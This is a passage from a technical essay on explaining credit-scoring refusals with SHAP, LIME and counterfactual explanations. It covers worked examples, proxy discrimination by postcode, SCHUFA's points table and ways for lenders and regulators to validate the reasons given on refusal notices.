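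Finally, the analyst chooses which output to explain. In the example with boosted trees, the score falls below the pass mark of 200 only when card use and history both have the applicant's values. If the analyst explains the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score, each of these features therefore gets a weight of −1/2, even though history counted for more than card use in the score. For a model that predicts default, the signs are reversed, so a positive weight counts against the applicant.

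### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of features. Four features form 16 sets, twelve form 4,096 and thirty form more than a billion. For each set, the analyst may have to run the model on every member of the reference group.

In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods that reduces this work. One of these methods, KernelSHAP, needs only the model's outputs. It runs the model on a sample of the sets and estimates the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear formula to the results. If the sample covers every set, the fit returns the exact values for the chosen reference group. Otherwise the result is an estimate, and a second run with a different sample may give slightly different weights.

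TreeSHAP works only on models built from decision trees, but it calculates Shapley values without sampling sets of features. It can do this because it follows each tree's limited number of branches instead of trying every combination of features.

"Exact" here means free of sampling error. The values still depend on the reference, which the two versions of TreeSHAP handle differently. One uses a reference group that the analyst supplies, and the other uses the number of training cases that went down each branch. The second is convenient but can be a poor fit for a refusal notice. Lenders often train their models on approved applicants, because only they have a repayment record, and approved applicants are neither of the two groups that the CFPB describes. An analyst who wants to follow the official comparison should supply the reference group and keep a record of it.

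### LIME, step by step

LIME does not divide up the distance from a reference. It approximates the complex model with a simple linear one that only has to be accurate near the applicant. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The method has five steps, and the analyst has something to choose at each of them:

1. **Generate similar cases.** The analyst makes up applicants by altering this applicant's values. They choose how many cases to generate, how far to alter the values, and whether related features should change together.
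2. **Query the model.** The lender's model scores every invented case. The analyst chooses whether to record the score, the probability of default or the decision.
3. **Weight the cases by closeness.** Cases that resemble the applicant count for more. The analyst chooses how to measure distance (is €1,000 less income a bigger change than one extra card application?) and how fast the weight falls as distance grows.
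4. **Fit a linear model.** The software finds the linear formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. The analyst chooses how many features the formula may contain and whether to penalise large coefficients.
5. **Read the coefficients.** The analyst chooses the units in which to report them.

The boosted-tree example is small enough to calculate by hand. We code each feature as 1 if a case has the applicant's value and 0 if it has the reference value, which gives four possible cases. We give the applicant's own case a closeness weight of 1 and divide the weight by four for each feature that differs from the applicant's.

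| Card use | Length of history | Model's score | Closeness weight | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 150 | 1 | 152 |
| 1 | 0 | 220 | 1/4 | 212 |
| 0 | 1 | 210 | 1/4 | 202 |
| 0 | 0 | 230 | 1/16 | 262 |

The best fit is 262 − 50 × card use − 60 × length of history. It is within 2 points of the model's score for the applicant but 32 points off for the reference case, because the analyst gave that case so little weight. The coefficients add up to −110, although the applicant's score is only 80 points below the reference case's.

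Those figures depend heavily on step 3. If all four cases count equally, the coefficients become −35 and −45. If the weight falls so steeply that cases with two changes hardly count, they approach −60 and −70. The coefficient for card use can therefore range from −35 to almost −60 points for the same applicant and model, and the method has no rule for choosing the right figure.

With equal weights, LIME matches the Shapley values here only because there are just two features. KernelSHAP is designed to match them. It fits the same kind of linear formula, but it takes the weights from Shapley's theory instead of from closeness, and it requires the formula to give exactly 230 for the reference and 150 for the applicant.

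The choice of closeness weights would make no difference on the additive scorecard. A linear formula coded in this way fits the scorecard perfectly, so LIME without a penalty on the coefficients returns the same gaps as subtraction.

Analysts may also run LIME on the raw values, in which case the coefficients are slopes. To turn a slope into a feature weight, the analyst has to choose a reference value here too, and multiply the slope by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference. Suppose the formula subtracts half a point for every percentage point of card use, and the reference is 45 percent. For an applicant at 85 percent, the weight is −0.5 × 40 = −20 points.

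### Choosing between the methods

The case for Shapley values is stronger when boosted trees refuse an applicant. The values add up to the full difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, they divide the effects of interactions between features by a fixed rule, and they agree with the official comparisons when the model is additive. TreeSHAP also gives the same result whenever the model, applicant and reference are the same, so a regulator can reproduce it.

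LIME also lets the analyst limit the explanation to a few features from the start and decide how many queries to run. This helps when the model is slow or the input is text, where the number of feature sets needed for Shapley values becomes unmanageable. LIME's coefficients describe how the model behaves near this applicant, which may be what someone wants to know. But the analyst has to defend a particular definition of "near", and a lender that tried several could choose the explanation it liked best. A lender could do the same with reference groups, though Regulation B does name two. Testing is needed to establish how accurate and stable the two methods are in practice.

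A scorecard needs neither method, and the only thing left to choose is the reference.

This is not just a textbook case. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, has replaced its old percentage score with one that runs from 100 to 999 points and simply adds up the points for twelve criteria. The new score has applied since 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA publishes how many points a person can get for each criterion, and several of the criteria resemble the features in the example:

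| Criterion | Points | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | Default settled | No default |
| Account and credit card inquiries in the past twelve months | 0 to 117 | Three or more | None |
| Age of current address | 0 to 94 | Up to seven months | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | Under six months | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | Under three months | 20 years or more |

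Suppose someone settled a payment default a year ago and has since applied for three credit cards, in different months. SCHUFA gives 135 points for a default settled a year ago, 129 below the maximum, and no points for three or more inquiries, 117 below the maximum. If the person has full points on everything else, the score is 999 − 129 − 117 = 753. This calculation is exact, and anyone with the table can check it.

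The maximum is also a reference, and a rather demanding one. Almost everyone loses points against it on the age of their address, because SCHUFA gives the full 94 only after 20 years in the same place. The same is true of bank contracts, for which SCHUFA also requires 20 years, and to a lesser extent of credit cards, for which it requires 15. To find out what sets a person apart from other applicants, an analyst would also need those applicants' average points.

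A bank's own model may use the SCHUFA score as one feature among several. While a default is unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells the bank that the default exists, so there are no points to compare.

In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations, analysed complaints about the score that reached its advice centres between March and May 2026. Several people had dropped from "excellent" or "very good" to a lower grade although nothing in their finances had changed. They could not find out which factors were responsible, even though SCHUFA calls the score completely transparent. These were selected, striking cases, so they do not show how common the problems are.

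The table of points shows where a person loses points under the new model. Explaining why their score dropped would also require the old model and the data it used, because the old and new scores come from different models.

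## What feature weights reveal about a refusal

Feature weights show which information counted and in which direction, which is the first of the regulator's four questions. Measured against all applicants, the person who scored 150 on the scorecard lost 35 points for a short credit history, 25 for debt-to-income, and 10 each for card use and recent applications. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes such weights as contrastive, meaning that they explain why the applicant got this score rather than the reference score. The applicant probably wants to know why the lender refused them rather than approved them, which is a different contrast.

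The sign of a weight also does not show which way the score would move if the value changed further. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, x, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². The average score in their population is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the input gets a weight of +2. This is the maximum score, so any change in x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive weight and their above-average x that a higher x would be better still. A credit model could behave similarly if it favoured people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, an example from *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

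*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows more generally that two models can give an applicant the same weights even though, near that applicant, a feature raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other. Someone who sees only the weights can then do no better than guess whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the score. The result applies to Shapley values, among other methods. A lender can largely avoid the problem by forcing the model to be monotonic, so that the score can only rise, or only fall, as a given feature increases. A regulator therefore has reason to ask the lender whether it has done so.

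### Finding a wrong entry

Weights can also help with the first half of question 3, whether the system used wrong information. Suppose the applicant's file wrongly includes a payment default by someone with a similar name. The scorecard gives 60 points to people without a default and none to people with one. If one applicant in six has a default, the average is 50 points, and the weight on this applicant's default is −50. As with the reasons on a US notice, the applicant can then dispute the entry.

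The weight roughly measures how many points the mistake took off. Correcting the mistake would add 60 points rather than 50, because the reference group includes some people who really did default.

Someone still has to check the entry against the original record. A mistake can also go unnoticed because the input has a small weight. Suppose the credit bureau has lost the first eight years of a fifteen-year credit history, and the remaining seven years match the average. The length of the history then gets a weight of zero and isn't listed as a reason for the refusal, although the full fifteen years would have raised the score. A regulator looking for mistakes should therefore ask for all the inputs, including those with small weights.

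### The same weights for two different refusals

Feature weights do not show what change would have altered the result, which is question 2. For example, two models might check for only two faults, high debt and a short credit history. One refuses only applicants with both faults, and the other refuses applicants with either. In the table, 1 means refusal and 0 means approval.

| Faults present | Model that refuses only for both | Model that refuses for either |
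|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Short history only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An applicant has both faults, and the reference person has neither. In the model that refuses only people with both faults, high debt changes nothing if the analyst adds it first and turns approval into refusal if the analyst adds it second, so its Shapley value is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. In the model that refuses anyone with at least one fault, high debt causes the refusal if added first and changes nothing if added second, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The calculation for history is the same, so each fault gets a weight of 0.5 in both refusals.

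Suppose the applicant pays off the debt and applies again. The model that refuses only people with both faults now approves them. The other model still refuses them because of their short history, and they could not have predicted this from the weights.

The difference between the two kinds of model grows with the number of faults. If there are ten, each gets a weight of 0.1 in both models, but correcting any one of them reverses the first model's refusal, while reversing the second's requires correcting all ten. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves more generally that, in the second kind of model, all the changed features get equal weights when the reference is an approved case and approval depends on making every change that separates it from the applicant.

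Feature weights do not show whether a fault was necessary or sufficient for a refusal. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a feature value is by changing only that feature and counting how often the output flips. It measures sufficiency by holding the feature fixed and varying all the others. In the model that refuses only when both faults are present, high debt is necessary for refusal but not sufficient, whereas in the model that refuses for either fault, it is sufficient but not necessary. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) shows that a Shapley value is the average amount that a feature adds to the sufficiency of a random set of other features. This average includes the effect of curing one fault alone, which is the change the feature makes when it is added last. But nobody can recover that effect from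 the average, because it is mixed with the changes the feature makes in all the other orders.

Reporting the separate effects instead of the average would distinguish the two models. In the first, each fault alone contributes 0 and the combination contributes 1. In the second, each fault alone contributes 1 and the combination subtracts 1, because an applicant can only be refused once.

Averaging can even give a decisive feature a weight of zero. Suppose a model raises the score for having many cards if a person uses little of their credit limits, and lowers it if they use a lot. The reference case, with few cards and low use, scores 215. Changing only the number of cards raises this to 225, and changing only the use lowers it to 205. An applicant with many cards and high use scores 195, just under the pass mark of 200. The number of cards adds 10 points if it is changed first and takes off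 10 if it is changed second, so its average effect is zero. Yet with few cards, the applicant would have scored 205 and passed.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and nonzero for an irrelevant one. It concludes that we should expect these values to mislead decision makers. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows that such cases exist but not how often they occur in credit models.

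### Closing the gaps on the scorecard

The scorecard has no interactions between features, yet its weights do not show what would have led to approval. The applicant needs 50 more points. Measured against all applicants, length of history has the largest weight, but closing that gap alone would bring the score only to 185. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) likewise observes that a feature can have a large SHAP or LIME weight without affecting the decision.

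Suppose the lender reports two reasons and the applicant reaches the reference average on both. If the reference is all applicants, the reasons are history and debt-to-income, and the new score is 150 + 35 + 25 = 210, a pass. If the reference is applicants who narrowly passed, the reasons are debt-to-income and card use, and the new score is 150 + 30 + 15 = 195, another refusal. Applicants who narrowly passed average only 205 points, so the applicant would have to close nearly all the gaps with them to pass, even though this comparison looks more relevant to someone who wants to pass.

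Percentages can make matters worse. Jander, in *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?*, imagines a bank telling an entrepreneur that her refusal was 30 percent due to her debt-to-income ratio, and asks whether paying off a loan would get her approved. The entrepreneur cannot tell, nor can she tell what the 30 percent is a share of. On the scorecard, debt-to-income accounts for 31 percent of the gap when the reference is all applicants and 55 percent when it is those who narrowly passed. The difficulty is that SHAP averages its results and measures from a reference other than the line between refusal and approval. Jander instead blames SHAP for measuring only associations between inputs and outputs, which is not quite right, because the interventional version does run the model on altered inputs.

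### Counterfactual explanations

The direct way to answer question 2 is to search for a change that reverses the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people about such changes. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The statement holds all other inputs constant, and anyone with access to the model can check it by rerunning the application with the higher income.

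They look for the smallest change that produces the desired output. The software searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered application, and y′ is the output the person wants.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original application and the altered one.
- λ sets how much a miss counts compared with distance. The software raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

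To make changes in income and years comparable, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, measured by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). They then add up the results. This tends to produce explanations in which only one or two features change.

For the two-fault models, counterfactuals give the information that the weights lack. If the model refuses only applicants who have both faults, the applicant can get approved by either paying off the debt or building up a longer history. The only counterfactual includes both changes if either fault is enough for a refusal.

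A weakness of counterfactual explanations is that many different changes may be enough for approval, and someone has to choose which to report. On the scorecard, bringing history and debt-to-income up to the average of all applicants gives 210, which is a pass. Leaving debt-to-income alone and bringing history, card use and recent applications up to the average gives 205, also a pass. Both explanations are true, and both include history, which the applicant can do little to improve except wait. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one type of sufficient reason. A lender using a standard tool can therefore probably report one way of getting approved, but not what all the ways have in common.

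The choice of distance measure can determine which change is smallest. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. When the distance measure ignored the inputs' different scales, the change for one student was to raise a college grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. After rescaling, the college grades stayed the same and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* points out that, in credit, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders would give the same applicant different advice.

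People also cannot usually change one input without affecting others. Someone who takes a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, and may be refused again. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the same criticism of counterfactual methods. Wachter and colleagues argue, however, that a reliable causal model of these connections is very hard to build, and that people can also use counterfactuals to check their data. Changing inputs separately is reasonable for that purpose, because a clerk who mistypes an income does not also change the length of employment.

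Some researchers recommend giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one. This helps the applicant, but each counterfactual a lender discloses reveals more of its model. A lender that discloses only one can choose whichever suits it, such as a change that would qualify the applicant for a loan at a high interest rate.

A counterfactual may be useful even when the applicant cannot change the factor it identifies. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a lender that refused a 55-year-old but would have approved them if they had been 50 or younger. This counterfactual gives the applicant evidence for a complaint about age discrimination.

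A regulator needs both weights and counterfactuals, and counterfactuals are a poor substitute for weights on question 1. If the model refuses only applicants who have both high debt and a poor history, and the lender tells one of them only "with lower debt, we would have approved you", that applicant never learns that history counted.

### A postcode that coincides with ethnicity

The second half of question 3 is whether the system used prohibited information. Suppose half of a lender's applicants live in postcode A, where nobody belongs to an ethnic minority, and half live in postcode B, where everyone does. The model uses only the postcode, approving everyone in A and refusing everyone in B. An analyst who suspects that the model is using a proxy for ethnicity adds ethnicity to the list of features and calculates the weights for a refused applicant from B.

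The average output across all applicants is 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5 to explain. The table gives the outputs for interventional values, which fill in a missing feature independently, and for conditional values, which fill it in from the observed correlation.

| Features with the applicant's value | Output, filled in independently | Output, filled in from the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
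| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When missing features are filled in independently, postcode raises the output by 0.5 in either order and ethnicity never changes it. As shares of the gap, the weights are 1 for postcode and 0 for ethnicity. When missing features are filled in using the correlation, whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 0.5. Ethnicity gets a share even if the correlation is imperfect. If 80 percent of the minority lived in B and 80 percent of everyone else in A, the shares for a minority applicant in B would be 0.7 for postcode and 0.3 for ethnicity.

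A regulator can see from weights of 1 for postcode and 0 for ethnicity that the model uses postcode and does not use ethnicity. These weights would support a claim by the lender that it never gave the model anyone's ethnicity. The regulator cannot tell from them that the model nevertheless sorts applicants perfectly by ethnic group.

Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that, among these applicants, ethnicity predicts the refusal as well as postcode does. But they do not establish which of the two the model uses. A model that used only ethnicity would get the same weights, because it would treat every actual applicant as a model that used only postcode would. Independent filling would give the ethnicity model a weight of 0 for postcode and 1 for ethnicity. This difference is essential for a regulator who has to decide whether a model uses a prohibited feature directly or uses a proxy.

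Counterfactuals can also fail to reveal that a decision depended on ethnicity. "If you had lived in postcode A, we would have approved you" can be true without mentioning ethnicity. Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, the absence of such a change is not evidence that it didn't. In their law school example, the final counterfactuals changed race for the Black students and only the exam score for the White students, even though the same network made all the predictions.

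### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which way of filling in features is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent filling, using essentially the postcode calculation with abstract variables. They separate a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. Only the entered values cause the output, however the real characteristics are connected. To find out what an input does, the analyst should therefore set it and leave the others at their usual distribution. On this view, it is a mistake to give weight to an input the program ignores.

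The main objection to independent filling is that it creates impossible applicants, here a member of the minority in postcode A. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to its use in risk management because such cases can produce implausibly large weights for highly correlated features. The model had no such applicants to learn from, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues add that a dishonest provider can exploit this. Other researchers have built models that discriminate against real people but not in the invented cases that KernelSHAP generates.

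Kumar and colleagues do not think filling in missing values from the correlation solves the problem. It requires another statistical model of how all the features are related, and the results depend on which features the analyst lists. In the postcode case, adding a third feature that also coincides with ethnicity, such as the language spoken at home, would cut each feature's share from a half to a third. Two audits of the same model could therefore report different weights for ethnicity, and a lender could make ethnicity's weight look smaller by adding such features to the list.

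Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who asks why a particular model refused an applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model, which means independent filling. Someone who uses a model to learn about the world, such as which genes affect the response to a drug, needs one that is true to the data and spreads the weight over correlated features.

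They tested the first claim on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by weight, and then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the ranking from independent filling. But in a linear model like theirs, a feature's weight under independent filling is exactly the change that results from setting that feature to the average. This ranking was therefore almost certain to do better, and the result is little evidence of how it would do on boosted trees.

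In a second example, they predicted five-year mortality without using body mass index. Filling in values from the correlation still gave body mass index some weight. They suggest that the same effect could reveal a model's reliance on a sensitive feature that its developers had left out. They note that other methods, such as ordinary correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

*Causal Shapley Values* takes a third position, dividing each feature's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that works through other features. If we assume that ethnicity influences where people live, ethnicity keeps its share of 0.5 in the postcode case, but all of it is indirect. This is probably the most informative description of a proxy, but it requires the analyst to defend a causal assumption, and the result depends on how that assumption enters the calculation. Under a related proposal that Kumar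 and colleagues discuss, which always switches causes before their effects, ethnicity would get the entire weight and postcode none.

I think the argument for independent filling is stronger for a refusal notice, because US law requires the factors that the system actually scored. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models may rely on different features from a correlated group, so a faithful ranking can change when the lender retrains the model. But a regulator investigating one refusal wants to know about the model that made it, and a change in the ranking after retraining would not make the original ranking wrong.

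When postcode is a suspected proxy for ethnicity, weights of 0.5 for each show only indirectly that postcode predicts ethnicity. A regulator who has the postcode and ethnicity of many applicants can measure that relationship directly, and can also compare refusal rates between ethnic groups.

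## Testing feature weights before relying on them

Lenders do not always check the reasons they send out. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), which came out that January, describes examinations of car lenders whose scoring models in some cases used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had never validated the process that selected the reasons for their refusal notices, so they could not show that the reasons were accurate. Examiners told them to test and validate it. The lenders sent in reports on their efforts, which the examiners were still reviewing at the time. (The CFPB generally writes "institutions" in the plural to keep firms anonymous, so there may have been only one.)

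The CFPB did not specify how to test such a process. It has since withdrawn the circular it cited on validating post-hoc explanations, but Regulation B still requires accurate reasons, and a lender can hardly know that its reasons are accurate without testing them. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Recalculate the weights and compare them with the notice.
2. Change the features that the notice names and see whether the score moves as predicted.
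3. Vary the reference and the random seed.
4. Compare the results of different methods.
5. Try the method on a model whose workings are known.

The analyst needs the model that made the decision, the applicant's inputs, the reference group, and the code and settings of the explanation method.

### Recalculating the weights

The boosted trees gave an applicant 150 points and the reference case 230, and the explanation gave weights of −35 for card use and −45 for length of history. To test these weights, the analyst first runs the model again on the stored inputs. If the score is not 150, the lender has kept the wrong inputs or the wrong version of the model, and the analyst needs the right ones before continuing. The analyst then recalculates the weights and checks that they add up to −80, the difference between the two scores. If they don't, the software may have used a different reference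 or explained a different output, such as the probability of default.

Comparing the weights with the notice is harder when the model has a thousand variables, because the lender has to condense them into about four reasons. Suppose thirty variables describe card use in slightly different ways and each takes off 2 points, while a single variable for length of history takes off 20. A lender that ranks individual variables will put history first. If it adds up the points for each reason, card use comes first with 60. Adding them up is usually better, since otherwise the applicant might never learn that card use lowered their score the most. Either way, the lender needs a written rule for choosing the reasons. The notice fails this test if the analyst follows the rule and arrives at different reasons.

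A pass shows only that the lender can repeat its calculation. A bad method may be perfectly repeatable.

### Changing the named features

On an additive scorecard, an analyst can easily predict the effect of changing a feature. If card use has a weight of −10, setting it to the reference value must add 10 points to the score.

When features interact, a correct weight can look wrong. In the boosted-tree example, card use has a weight of −35, but resetting it adds 60 points, or only 10 if the analyst has already reset length of history. The analyst should therefore work out what the weights imply before running the model. Here, they imply that the two changes from resetting card use average 35 points and that resetting both features adds 80.

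When a model has many features, a simpler check is to compare the features named in the notice with those it leaves out. The analyst resets the four named features together and records how much the score rises, then repeats this with perhaps 100 random sets of four other features. Resetting the named features should raise the score more than resetting almost any of the random sets.

There are three warning signs:

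- The score does not move. The method may have given weight to a feature that the model ignores, as conditional Shapley values can.
- The score moves in the wrong direction.
- Features that the notice leaves out move the score more than those it names.

None of these proves that the weights are wrong. If a model refuses anyone with at least one of ten faults, and an applicant has all ten, correcting four of them does not change the decision, even if the weights are right. In such a case, the analyst should still look for interactions between features, and the lender should not suggest to the applicant that correcting those four faults would help.

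To validate the method as a whole, the lender has to repeat the test on many refusals. If the test finds no failures in 300 randomly chosen refusals, the true failure rate is probably below 1 percent, because a method that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing that result. The lender should decide what counts as a failure, and how many it will accept, before it sees the results.

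### Varying the reference and the seed

The applicant's main reason on the scorecard was length of history when the reference group was all applicants, and debt-to-income when it was applicants who narrowly passed. This difference is a problem if the lender cannot say which group it used or chooses one case by case, but it is not a fault in the method. The analyst can also draw several samples of, say, 500 people from the same reference group. If the reasons change from sample to sample, the samples are too small.

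*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* found that the reference also matters a great deal for integrated gradients, a related method for neural networks. A reference with all features at their minimum generally gave better results than one with all features at their average. According to the paper, nobody can tell in advance which reference suits a task without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

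Varying the random seed tests methods that rely on sampling, such as KernelSHAP and LIME. Suppose over 20 runs on the same refusal, the weight for recent applications ranges from −8 to −14 and the weight for age of address from −9 to −13. The lender has room for only one of them in its notice, so the applicant's fourth reason depends on the seed. The usual remedy is a larger sample, but halving the random variation takes about four times as many model runs. If the two weights are practically equal, the lender could instead report both.

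Once a model is trained, TreeSHAP's weights do not vary with the random seed, but this isn't evidence that they are the right ones. Retraining the model with a different seed can change the weights, because it produces a different model.

### Comparing methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusal in another.

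Almost all of the interviewees thought that comparing the sizes of weights from different methods made little sense. LIME gave −50 and −60 in one version of the boosted-tree example, where the Shapley values were −35 and −45, but both methods put history first and gave both features a negative sign. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured agreement on the top features, their order and their signs. Suppose two methods give these four reasons for a refusal, with a minus sign for features that lowered the score:

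| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of history (−) | Debt-to-income (−) |
| 2 | Debt-to-income (−) | Length of history (−) |
| 3 | Card use (−) | Card use (+) |
| 4 | Recent applications (−) | Age of address (−) |

The methods share three of the four features, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only card use has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.25. Only history and debt-to-income have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 0.5. No feature matches on both rank and sign.

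In experiments, explanation methods tended to agree less on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications with twenty features, than on criminal justice data with seven. They also often agreed less for neural networks than for logistic regression. Twenty-five practitioners were also shown pairs of conflicting explanations, and 86 percent of their responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve the conflict.

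The 2022 results are weak evidence of how often today's tools disagree, but the analyst can still use the measures to decide what to test. If SHAP and LIME give card use opposite signs, the analyst can run the model with lower card use and see how the output changes. Both methods may also be right, because they calculate different things.

Agreement between explanation methods is fairly weak evidence that they are accurate. Two methods may make the same mistake if both run the model on applicants who could not exist. Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. If a lender did this, agreement would partly reflect the training, and the other tests would matter more.

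### Trying the method on a known model

The easiest test uses a scorecard, a model whose workings are known. For each feature, the interventional Shapley value must equal the difference between the applicant's points and the reference points, so any other result means there is a mistake in the code or the sample is too small. The analyst can then write a slightly harder scoring formula that ignores several features and includes one interaction whose effect they can calculate by hand. A method fails if it gives weight to the ignored features or gets the interaction wrong. A method that passes may still fail on a lender's much larger model, but failing on a small one is a good reason not to use the method.

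In June 2026, two Bank of England staff members, Cickovic and Serafino, tried something similar on a larger scale in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank's staff blog that gives their own views. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

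The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. To each model they applied SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe a model's behaviour across all cases. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking built into the data, and repeated the experiment 500 times. Rank agreement runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It was close to 1 when the features were independent, but when they were correlated the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs agreement was negative. Some of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten.

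This is less damning than it sounds, because Cickovic and Serafino scored the explanations against the process that generated the data, whereas a regulator asks about the model that the lender trained. Suppose default depends only on the loan amount, and the monthly repayment is almost perfectly correlated with it. A random forest might use each about half the time. An explanation that splits the weight equally would then be right about the forest, but their scoring method would count it as wrong.

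In a linear regression, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so apart from sampling error these values describe the regression accurately. If they rank the features differently from the process that generated the data, either the regression has learned different coefficients or the two rankings measure different things.

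The simulation is better evidence against using weights to find out what causes people to default, and it concerns overall rankings rather than the reasons for one decision. Even so, the post's recommendations are sensible for a lender. One is to group related features and report weights for the group, which would put the loan amount and monthly repayment under one reason. Another is to test how the output responds to hypothetical changes in the inputs.

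In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested explanations of individual predictions, including those from his own method of the same name, which filters out directions in which the model's output rarely varies. He works at Credit Karma, a consumer finance company. He created three artificial tasks with twenty features, most of them irrelevant, and trained a neural network on each task. The table gives the average rank agreement with the known answer for three of the five methods he compared.

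| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

LIME did nearly as well as Katakam's method on the linear task and much worse on the other two, as expected from a method that fits a linear formula. SHAP gave 41 percent of its weight to irrelevant features on the nonlinear task and 50 percent on the task with interactions. AGOP-IxG came first in seven of the nine comparisons across three tasks and three measures.

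AGOP-IxG did not keep this lead on real data. Katakam ranked the features of two public datasets, one of them on credit card defaults, then removed the top features and retrained the network to see how far its accuracy fell. The five methods' results were so close that none was clearly best. On the credit card data, LIME had the best average result and AGOP-IxG came third.

The objection to the Bank staff's simulation also applies to his artificial tasks, although he partly anticipated it. He left out cases that the network got wrong, because it might have used different features there. But on the two harder tasks the network fitted its training data perfectly, including the random errors, so it may have learned something from the irrelevant features even in cases it got right. An explanation that gives those features some weight could then be accurate. The experiments also used only neural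 networks and a version of SHAP designed for them, so they are weak evidence about TreeSHAP on boosted trees.

The analyst can avoid the objection by explaining a formula they wrote themselves instead of a model trained on data from that formula. This removes any gap between what the model was meant to learn and what it computes.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

A lender might want to choose a method that experts recommend instead of running these tests. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods against the Act. For Article 86, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, came second with 0.68.

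These figures rest heavily on expert judgement. Each method received a score from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and sparsity (using few features). ChatGPT drafted the scores from a set of guidelines, and the three researchers then reviewed the literature and changed every score. A legal expert on the team interpreted which properties each article requires, although Article 86 does not mention stability or sparsity. Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance.

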